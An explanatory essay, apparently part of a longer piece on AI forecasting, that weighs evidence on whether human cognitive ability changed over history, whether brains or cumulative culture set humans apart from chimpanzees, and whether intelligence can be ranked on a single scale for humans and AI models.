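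A smaller brain isn't necessarily less capable. Albert Einstein's was about 1,291 millilitres, slightly below the recent average, and Neanderthals' brains were as large as those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* draws the safest conclusion, that the growth of technology over the last 10,000 years can't have come from larger brains.

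### Tools, art and the long wait for farming

Archaeologists used to describe modern behaviour as a sudden revolution about 50,000 years ago, and Richard Klein proposed that a genetic mutation had triggered it. Others, including Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, argued that its elements had appeared one by one in Africa over a much longer period. The engraved ochre and shell beads that predate Roodman's range for language support the gradual account, as does the change in tools. Reich describes a new way of making stone tools that spread 300,000 to 400,000 years ago and probably required a mental advance, followed by a second, less dramatic change between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, when art and bead necklaces also became more common.

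Neither account dates the underlying capacity very well. A cave painting proves that people could paint by the time it was made, but people could have had the capacity earlier and left no paintings. People in 1700, for example, had the mental capacity to build aeroplanes but didn't build any.

Farming provides a better argument. According to Reich, nearly everyone alive today has ancestors in a population that lived around 70,000 years ago. Its descendants spread to Europe, East Asia, New Guinea and eventually the Americas, and none of them farmed until about 12,000 years ago. Then people in several of these regions, some of whom had no contact with the others, took up farming and later built states. The simplest explanation is that their shared ancestors already had the necessary abilities.

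The unusually stable climate that followed the Ice Age may have triggered farming. Patel finds it odd that one change in climate would lead to farming in so many different environments, and Reich admits he does too. The mental abilities needed for farming may also have evolved separately in each region, but then much the same mental change would have had to happen several times within a few thousand years, without any contact to spread it.

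The same argument may apply further back in time. Some peoples of southern and central Africa have much of their ancestry from groups that separated from other humans perhaps 200,000 years ago or more, and Reich notes that people from these populations can go to college and do everything that anyone else can. He therefore thinks it is possible, though far from certain, that the full set of human abilities is 200,000 to 300,000 years old. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, but much less informative about whether average ability has shifted within the human range.

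### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Geneticists have looked for a mutation that could have created the modern mind. If one had spread to everybody between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, nearly all living people would share a recent common ancestor for the part of their DNA where it occurred. Reich and his colleagues searched for such parts in 2016 and found none with a common ancestor more recent than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago. This is strong evidence against Klein's single mutation, but it does not rule out many small genetic changes that together shifted how people thought.

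More recent research has found small changes of this kind. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for genetic variants that steadily became more or less common after allowing for migration, a sign that natural selection was favouring one version. They found 479 places in the genome where they were more than 99% confident of selection, while the largest earlier study had found 21. Selection of this kind accounted for only about 2% of all the change in how common variants were, and most of the rest came from migration and chance. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomes the study as confirmation of his 2007 finding that human evolution had accelerated.

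Thousands of variants affect how people think, and most have effects too small to detect separately. Akbari and colleagues therefore used *polygenic scores*, which add up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in living people. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, and on an IQ test it is 15 points.) The team found no such trend in the score for brain volume.

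Migration can easily produce a false trend. The score for height seemed to have changed enormously until Akbari and colleagues corrected for migration, after which they found no significant change. They therefore retested the schooling result with genetic associations that other researchers had measured in East Asia. Those associations can't reflect the mixing of populations in Europe, yet the variants still showed the same upward trend. A comparison using family studies, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of home life, gave weaker evidence in the same direction. At least some of these variants probably did change in frequency, so the strictest version of the claim that human minds have stayed the same is hard to defend.

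### Why the scores do not measure ability

It is much harder to know what changed. There were no schools or IQ tests for most of the period, so selection can't have favoured success at them. Genetic variants associated with more schooling today are also associated with having a first child later, less body fat and faster walking. Reich suggests that the variants might reflect something like planning or delaying gratification. Selection might also have favoured parents who had fewer children and invested more in each one. He stresses that both ideas are speculative.

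A change in the score also predicts a smaller change in the trait. Patel notes that a rise of about one standard deviation would have moved the average person to the 85th percentile, and calls this a huge effect on something like intelligence. But that percentile describes the score, which predicts only some of the differences between people. Suppose the score accounts for a tenth of the differences in test results today. Its correlation with the results is then the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of about 0.24 standard deviations (0.32 × 0.74) in the results, or roughly 3.5 IQ points, assuming that the variants had the same effects then as now. The true change could be larger, because variants missing from the score may also have shifted, or ability may not have changed at all.

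Comparing the genetic scores of different populations is even less reliable. Reich mentions that European hunter-gatherers' scores for intelligence tests are about three standard deviations below today's average. Taken literally, this would mean that most of them could barely have looked after themselves, yet they survived for thousands of years using skills that few modern people could master. Part of the problem, Hawks explains, is that researchers often detect a genetic marker near the variant that has the real effect. The two usually occur together in the population studied but may not in another, so a score based on British people can be badly wrong for ancient hunters or for people living elsewhere today. Populations also live in different environments, which affect both schooling and test results. A gap in average scores between two living populations is therefore not evidence of a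 gap in inherited ability.

The timing of the change is more useful to a forecaster. According to Reich, selection on the variants associated with intelligence tests was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, and the study detects almost none since. In Iceland, the schooling score fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation during the 20th century. Yet the world's population has grown nearly fiftyfold in 2,000 years, and average income has risen more than thirtyfold since 1800, according to Muehlhauser's figures. The study found no sign that people became genetically better at thinking shortly before the Industrial Revolution, at least in Europe and the Middle East.

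### Test scores rose without genetic change

Scores on intelligence tests can change much faster than genes. The psychologist James Flynn found that Americans gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Young Dutch men gained about 20 points in thirty years on a test in which people complete abstract patterns. Most people never noticed because test publishers regularly reset the average to 100.

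Natural selection can't raise scores by that much in two generations. Researchers in Norway also found both a rise and a later fall when they compared brothers, who have the same parents, so changes in which families had more children can't explain the trend. Longer schooling, better health and more practice at abstract questions probably contributed.

Flynn doubted that people had become more intelligent in every sense. If scores had risen three points a decade for a century, the average person at the start would score about 70 by the standards at the end, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. People in 1900 clearly managed their lives better than that. They may have had less practice at the kinds of thinking the tests require. Inherited capacity can stay the same while developed skill changes a great deal. A Stone Age adult would probably do badly on a modern test even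 if a Stone Age baby raised today would do well.

### What follows if minds were nearly constant

Chapman's argument is right about the differences between periods. If people with similar minds lived in both Ice Age camps and industrial cities, then accumulated knowledge, institutions and population size must explain most of the difference. But this doesn't show that intelligence matters less than those factors. In models of growth from ideas, technology can improve even if each person's chance of inventing something never rises, but there would be no inventions if that chance were zero.

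The difficulty is that nobody can estimate the effect of something that hardly varied. Suppose that ability is a single quantity that could double, which is itself disputable, and that

growth rate = 2% × ability^k

where today's ability is 1 and k measures how strongly growth depends on it. As long as ability stays at 1, every value of k produces exactly the same history.

| k | Growth with ability at 1 | Growth with ability at 2 | New doubling time |
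|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 35 years |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 18 years |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 5 years |

Someone who expects smarter AI to change little therefore needs separate evidence that k is small, such as evidence that research is mostly delayed by the need for experiments, equipment or permission, which a cleverer researcher would need just as much. Someone who expects faster change than any in the past needs evidence that k is large. Without it, the lack of historical examples is a reason to be less certain, and it makes modest growth no less likely than an explosion.

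They also need AI to be better than human minds, not just more plentiful. An AI company that runs a million copies of an average researcher increases the number of researchers without raising ability in the formula. History is fairly informative about the effect of adding researchers, because the number of people producing ideas has grown enormously.

The 20th-century rise in test scores may be the nearest thing to a historical test. American scores rose by nearly a full standard deviation in 46 years, while long-run US growth stayed at around 2%. If k were very large and the tests measured what inventors need, growth should have sped up. But new ideas were also becoming harder to find, which could have offset the benefit, and the tests may have measured something other than what inventors need. This is therefore weak evidence against a very large k, and it covers only changes within the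 human range.

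## Did brains or culture set humans apart from chimpanzees?

Human ability has varied too little in recorded history to show what a large increase would do, so some writers look back to the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees about six million years ago. Humans have since built cities and nuclear weapons, while chimpanzees still use sticks and stones. If a modest improvement in brains caused that difference, a modest improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. But the difference may have come mainly from *cumulative culture*, knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. In that case, better brains alone might achieve much less.

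### Yudkowsky's argument from brains

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks it is obvious that humans have got far more out of their minds than chimpanzees have, since "we landed on the Moon and they didn't". The argument needs five premises:

1. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar basic plan.
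2. Natural selection produced the difference through small genetic changes, without any foresight.
3. Humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
4. Most of that power came from better individual brains.
5. AI developers can make improvements at least as large, including improvements beyond the human level.

If all five are true, a fairly small advance in AI could bring an enormous gain in power.

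Yudkowsky says human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, while other researchers say three times, but he doesn't think size explains much. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if an early ancestor had needed only a brain four times as large to become human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains process information.

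He also argues that better thinking kept bringing benefits as human brains evolved. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would have favoured a smaller brain that saved the energy. Instead brains grew, much as people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient. This is a good argument that our ancestors benefited from more thinking while their brains were growing, but the benefit was in surviving and having children, which is very different from building rockets.

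### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the argument in 2018, and Richard Ngo quotes his answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano points out that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or building up knowledge. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three, even though those changes had not evolved.

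Christiano thinks our ancestors suddenly improved at some skills because evolution hadn't selected for them before. Similarly, if a breeder selected dogs for thick coats for a hundred generations and then started selecting for skill at herding sheep, herding would suddenly improve, but only because the breeder had ignored it before. Selection doesn't favor skills because they will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, although the group may gain a great deal.

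AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find simple, useful changes early, and usefulness should grow more steadily. Ngo notes that the steady AI progress Christiano describes is still much faster than in any mainstream forecast.

Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that people can program computers using brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Whatever selection favoured, the change that produced those brains also made a huge range of other abilities possible. This is the best response to Christiano because it means a small change in a mind can have very wide effects. But it doesn't show that developers would make such a change suddenly, without first building anything half as useful.

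Ngo tests Christiano's reply by asking why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 45% chance that Christiano has the main reason, which is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. He gives 40% to the explanation that these skills are not very useful to animals with weaker general and social abilities, and 15% to the explanation that they are too complex for such animals to acquire. If either of the last two is right, culture becomes valuable or possible only once other abilities reach a certain level, and AI might also improve abruptly once it has the right combination of skills.

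He then asks whether developers could overlook something as important as culture. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers of modern AI systems also choose only a goal and a training method, and training determines most of the details, so a badly chosen goal could miss important abilities just as natural selection did. A reader replied on the Alignment Forum that, since humans evolved, some simple changes must have given chimpanzee-like animals culture, and that the real question is whether developers would fail to find the equivalent. Ngo concludes that Christiano's reply is plausible but far from fully convincing.

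Progress since then fits Christiano's picture fairly well. According to METR's measurements, the length of task that AI systems can complete has grown extremely fast, but over many models rather than in a single leap. A leap could still come later.

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that evolution is a "very bad reference class" for AI training. An animal's brain learns through billions of small steps during its life and then dies, and evolution makes only one small adjustment before the next brain starts again from almost nothing. Once people could pass on what they had learned, progress was bound to speed up, because so much learning had previously been lost. Developers do not throw away a model's learning, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump from AI. However, other animals pass on some learning too. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees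 and other animals* mention elephants and killer whales, neither of which has developed technology, so something else must also have been different about humans, such as how accurately they copy each other.

### Henrich's argument from culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, disputes premise 4, that the power came from better individual brains. Harvard Magazine describes his favourite evidence, European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. Many could not find food or make suitable clothes, although local people had lived there comfortably for thousands of years. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's but lacked the knowledge that local people had inherited.

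Henrich argues that culture also shaped the human body. Cooking starts to break food down before people eat it, which helps explain why they have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size. He thinks the brain tripled in size over the last two million years mainly because people needed to learn and store what others knew, which would make larger brains partly a result of culture.

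Small improvements in copying can make a great difference to how much knowledge a group keeps. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass from one learner to the next. Suppose an inventor teaches a skill to one person, who teaches it to another, until someone gets it wrong and the skill is lost. Counting the inventor,

average number of people who have the skill = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of copying it correctly)

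| Chance of copying correctly | People who have the skill before it is lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

An improvement from 90% to 99% makes the skill last ten times as long. If the group invents one new skill in each generation, the right-hand column also gives the number of skills it will eventually have. A modest change in the brain could therefore have led to a huge change in power by helping people learn from each other, even if it made no individual much better at solving new problems.

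### Tests of children and chimpanzees

The best-known experiment on this question gave the same tests to young children and apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, chose children aged two and a half because they had not yet been to school or learned to read. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each child and ape took 16 kinds of test, for a total of three to five hours over several days.

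The physical tests covered space, quantities and cause and effect. In one, an experimenter hid a reward under a cup and moved the cups around. The social tests covered communication, understanding what another person was looking at or trying to do, and learning by watching. To test learning by watching, the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube and recorded whether the child or ape used the same method.

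| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Age | 2½ | 3 to 21, average 10 | 3 to 10, average 6 |
| Correct on physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tests | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tests as a whole. They were better at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities, while the children were better at using a clue, such as a rattling noise, to find a reward. On the social tests, the children scored about twice as high. The gap was especially large on the test of learning by watching. Henrich notes in *The Secret of Our Success* that most of the children got a perfect score on this test and most of the apes scored zero.

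Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that the results contradict the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. If that were the only difference, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test.

The equal scores on physical tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 13 macaques and five baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most of them. Chimpanzees did better on cause and effect mainly because no monkey used the stick, and the macaques beat both ape species on the tests of following gaze and intentions. In a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens also did about as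 well as great apes. If these tests can barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, they could easily miss an important difference between chimpanzees and children.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that some of the physical tests may have been too easy and some of the social ones too hard to reveal differences between monkeys and apes. They also warn that researchers originally designed many of the tests to study skills specific to humans. The social tests were also biased because the experimenter was always human, so apes had to learn from another species while children did not.

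The subjects' ages also limit what the experiment can show. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how much of their improvement since childhood comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain. It is still good evidence that children learn from people unusually well from an early age.

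### Does a larger population have better tools?

If culture is the source of human power, larger and better-connected groups should have better technology, because more people can invent things and teach them to others. In examples from Henrich reported by Harvard Magazine, innovation rose in Britain after 1840, when anyone could send a letter for a penny, and fell in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons where people had exchanged ideas.

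The clearest evidence about simpler technology comes from the Pacific. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the traditional fishing tools of ten island societies. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the pattern was loose. Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with about 8,000.

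Critics doubt that the pattern applies generally. The archaeologist Mark Collard and his colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted the complexity of tools better than population size did. People in cold places with short hunting seasons need specialised equipment, even if there are few of them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and several co-authors argued that neither the theory nor the archaeological evidence supports population size as a general explanation for past changes in technology. Kremer's comparison of regions that rising seas cut off from each other supports the population explanation, but it covers only a handful of cases.

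Even if population size matters, it explains differences between groups that all have human brains. The smallest Pacific societies had far better tools than any group of chimpanzees. The island studies support Henrich's view that knowledge accumulates in groups, but they do not show whether chimpanzees in larger groups would develop anything similar.

### Vinding's argument that the gain cannot be repeated

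Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* uses the cultural account to argue that AI will not differ from people in the way people differ from chimpanzees. He describes the human-chimpanzee difference as a step from zero to one. Humans acquired language that can express abstract ideas and began to improve on their ancestors' technology, while chimpanzees have neither ability. An AI system might use both abilities much better than people do, but it can't repeat that step because humans already have them.

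Vinding uses science as his example. People can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could improve the predictions only slightly. A chimpanzee can't understand human politics at all, but people could use physics and economics to understand a good deal about even a very advanced AI. Like Chapman, Vinding points out that most of the gap in power opened up between early humans and modern ones.

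He is right that some steps can happen only once, but that doesn't limit the size of later gains. By his definition, everything since people first improved a tool is merely a matter of degree, including the Industrial Revolution and a thirtyfold rise in average income. If AI brought another change of that size, it would transform the world even though it would also count as a matter of degree.

Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013. He accepts that the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a threshold our ancestors crossed once. But he asks why printing and industry brought such large gains if all the important progress came from crossing it. He suspects that people may be only "1% over the threshold", because they still share knowledge slowly and imperfectly. He also admits that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, and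 nobody has measured which matters more.

### Why both sides can use the same facts

Brains and culture probably multiplied each other's effects, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose that

power = individual ability × effect of sharing knowledge

and that both start at 1. Ability then rises tenfold and the effect of sharing rises a hundredfold, so power rises from 1 to 1,000. The figures are invented.

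| Which changes first | Power gained when ability rises | Power gained when sharing improves |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 9 | 990 |
| Sharing | 900 | 99 |

Better brains get less than 1% of the credit in the first row and about 90% in the second, even though both rows end with the same economy of skills and knowledge. Culture seems more important to someone who starts with human brains and then watches culture accumulate, while brains seem more important to someone who imagines giving human culture to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky takes the second approach when he argues that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between brains.

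Individual ability and the sharing of knowledge probably rose together. Henrich thinks genes and culture have influenced each other for more than a million years. There is also some evidence from orangutans that learning from others is connected to solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers propose that selection for learning from others also improved the ability to learn alone. The study compared only two species, so other differences between them could be responsible. But if the explanation is right, even a purely cultural account of human evolution would include an increase in individual intelligence.

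### AI could also accumulate knowledge

AI systems can benefit from culture too, so the cultural account does not necessarily make powerful AI less likely. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and do not have to rediscover what people already know. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that a modern language model would have been much use in 1950, when there was no internet to train it on. That is a good reason to give culture much of the credit for what AI can do, but developers can now train models on the internet.

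AI systems can also spread abilities in ways that people can't. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as another reader points out, while a company can copy an AI system in minutes. The copies don't grow old, and no expertise is lost when one stops running. If humans became powerful by sharing knowledge, AI that shared it much better might become very powerful without being much cleverer than a person.

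The size of this advantage is hard to estimate. In the copying example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would again make a skill last ten times as long. But people already keep knowledge in books and computers, so losing it is no longer their main problem. Faster copying would help most where a shortage of skilled people slows progress, and much less where everyone is waiting for the result of an experiment. A million copies of one system might also repeat the same mistake.

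### What a single case can support

Humans are the only species known to have gained this much power over others, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no further examples. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, which sometimes kill them. Among non-human animals, the cleverest species in an area doesn't usually dominate the rest. More intelligence therefore doesn't reliably bring more power, and humans may have gained theirs by crossing a threshold in reasoning, copying or both. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level.

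The comparison proves that a very large gap in power can arise between two species with closely related brains. But it can't be used to calculate how much power a given improvement adds. A brain three times as large doesn't correspond to an AI model with three times as many parameters or three times as much training compute, and Yudkowsky himself says that the growth of the human brain reveals very little about the size of the returns.

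The human case is also a poor guide to speed. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated millions of years ago, but nearly all growth in human population and technology came after farming began, and much of it in the last three centuries. A forecaster could use this history to argue that a new kind of mind takes millions of years to transform the world, or that it can do so in a few hundred years once enough knowledge has built up. We can't use either figure to predict how long AI systems would take, because they start with that knowledge.

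## Can animals, people and AI be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

People who argue from chimpanzees to AI often draw intelligence as a line. A mouse is near the left end, a chimpanzee is further right, the least and most gifted humans are close together beyond the chimpanzee, and a future machine is far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a chart like this in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the chart is right, AI could take decades to get from the mouse to the chimpanzee and then pass the whole human range in months. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a blog post that defends such charts, describes the human range as "a very narrow band" and takes seriously the possibility that AI will leap over it.

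The idea of an intelligence explosion also relies on a single scale of intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity.

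These forecasts treat intelligence as a *scalar*, a quantity that a single number can express. Weight is a scalar, so we can rank any two objects by weight. Critics doubt that we can rank minds by intelligence in the same way.

### Three minds and three abilities

Suppose three minds take tests of three abilities, each scored out of 10. Each of the last two columns is a weighted average of the scores, with 60% of the weight on one ability and 20% on each of the others. All the scores are invented.

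| Mind | Recalling facts | Solving new puzzles | Finishing long projects | Average if facts count most | Average if puzzles count most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

B is at least as good as C at everything and better at something, so no choice of weights can put C ahead. But A comes first if facts count most and last if puzzles count most, and we can't determine the right weights from the scores.

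As the list of abilities grows, it becomes rare for one mind to beat another on all of them. If abilities were unrelated and two minds were equally likely to win on each, one mind would win on all three abilities in a quarter of comparisons, but on all ten in only one comparison out of 512. A single ranking is therefore much more useful if minds that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others.

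### Kelly's squirrel

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis as one critic who thinks the idea of superintelligence wrongly assumes that intelligence has a single dimension.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) compares a single scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly thinks each animal has its own mix of abilities, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

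That conclusion goes too far. In the table, B is better than C in a clear sense, and a machine that beat people at everything would be smarter than people in the same sense. Kelly doubts that anyone could build such a machine, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything should lose to specialised machines.

So far, language models are evidence against him. According to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the AI-progress research group Epoch AI, early models trained on fairly unselected web text quickly overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. A trade-off could still exist for a fixed amount of computing power, but developers have been able to keep adding more.

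### Chollet on skill and surroundings

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that his field kept switching between defining intelligence as success at particular tasks and defining it as the ability to adapt to unfamiliar ones. A chess program is very good at its task but has almost no ability to adapt. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, explains that Chollet distrusted test scores because a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data. Two systems with the same score may therefore perform very differently once the task changes.

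Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about people. Humans achieve their goals only in a narrow range of environments, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in the sky. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server stopped working in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how well we live in the ocean.

Tools are also part of the environment. A reader of *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* notes that ChatGPT could not reliably work out what a JavaScript program would do, but could find out if someone let it run the program. A score therefore measures how a mind performs in a particular setting, so a forecaster has to ask whether the workplace will resemble the test.

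### Strange and jagged intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", better than any person at some things and worse than most people at others, in combinations that no human has. They imagine a formula, Model X, that gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56. Someone could always propose a roughly as plausible Model Y, with different weights, that gave a very different score. They conclude that one absurd mistake doesn't prove a system unintelligent, since people fall for optical illusions, and that a high IQ test score doesn't prove broad ability.

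Their argument shows that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but not how often reasonable sets of weights produce different rankings. Mind A moved from first to last because its abilities were so uneven. A mind that led by a wide margin on nearly everything would come first with almost any weights.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this same unevenness "jagged". In one of her examples, a school arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 190, whether or not five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. But researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse when the problems included irrelevant details like this one. Mitchell says that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI.

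Particular examples of jaggedness go out of date quickly. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. OpenAI released o3 the next day, and a reader who tried the same request on it got the right length. The author replied that he had expected the failure to disappear, but was surprised to find it in a model that could write code and speak dozens of languages. He has a point, because a forecaster who crosses off each weakness as developers fix it still doesn't know how many others there are.

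### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued publicly with another leading AI researcher about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

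Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains, like today's large AI models, could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

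LeCun was describing what people do well, whereas Hassabis was describing what they could learn. Hassabis is probably right that human learning is unusually flexible. But his argument is of little use to a forecaster, who has to say what a system will do by a certain date and at a certain cost, because "given enough time" specifies neither a date nor a cost.

LeCun and his coauthors later proposed a different goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They want AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can also do useful things people can't. They reject the term "general", but their goal is very close to AI that is better than humans at every ability that matters.

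### The general factor in human tests

Human test scores provide the best case for a single scale. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. The *general factor*, usually written *g*, is a statistical summary of this tendency.

To calculate it, a researcher first rescales every test so that the scores have the same average and spread. The next step is to work out how strongly each pair of tests correlates, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect match. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of all the tests that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, a common measure of *g*. In the simple case where every pair of tests has the same correlation,

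share of variation explained = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

If ten tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with one another, a single common factor accounts for 46% of the differences in scores. According to Krakauer, the usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. Roughly half the differences in people's scores therefore come from something else, such as a gift for languages or a bad day.

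Among people, the choice of tests and weights makes little difference. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, so Model X and Model Y would usually rank a group of people in much the same order. The general factor also predicts success at school and work fairly well.

Psychologists have never agreed on what causes the pattern. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because each draws on a sample of many small abilities, and the samples overlap. More recently, others have suggested that skills help each other develop. Reading, for example, improves a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If either of these later explanations is right, *g* is a useful summary of many abilities and need not be a single power in the brain.

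A correlation among people's abilities also reflects what people have in common, including the same basic kind of brain. Adults who are quick at arithmetic tend to know more words, but a pocket calculator is faster at arithmetic than any of them and has no vocabulary. Researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice too. Separate factors for mice and people would let us rank individuals within each species, but not compare mice with people.

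A further problem with giving AI tests designed for people, as Mitchell notes, is that the designers assumed the test-taker wouldn't have memorised large parts of the internet.

### The general factor in AI test scores

Researchers have repeated Spearman's exercise on AI models, using benchmarks (the standard tests of AI) in place of mental tests. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor this way. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The table compares Ilić and Gignac's result with Krakauer's and with one from Kearns's 2026 Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

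| Study | AI models | Tests | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% of the variation the tasks share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Other studies also differ on how much of the variation between AI models one factor explains. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI found only about half, using a more varied set of tests that included software, maths, games and images. The share also depends on the type of test. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), one factor explained nearly all the differences between models on two broad benchmarks, but much less on tests of maths, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

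Most of these figures are higher than the human ones, partly because the models come from different years. If we gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, we would find a very large general factor because the older children would do better at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns about this effect, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

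Krakauer also suggests that AI is becoming less one-dimensional. On four tests, the main factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after developers began training models to reason step by step. The two groups had only eight and four models, far too few to confirm a change.

### Ability or the scale of training?

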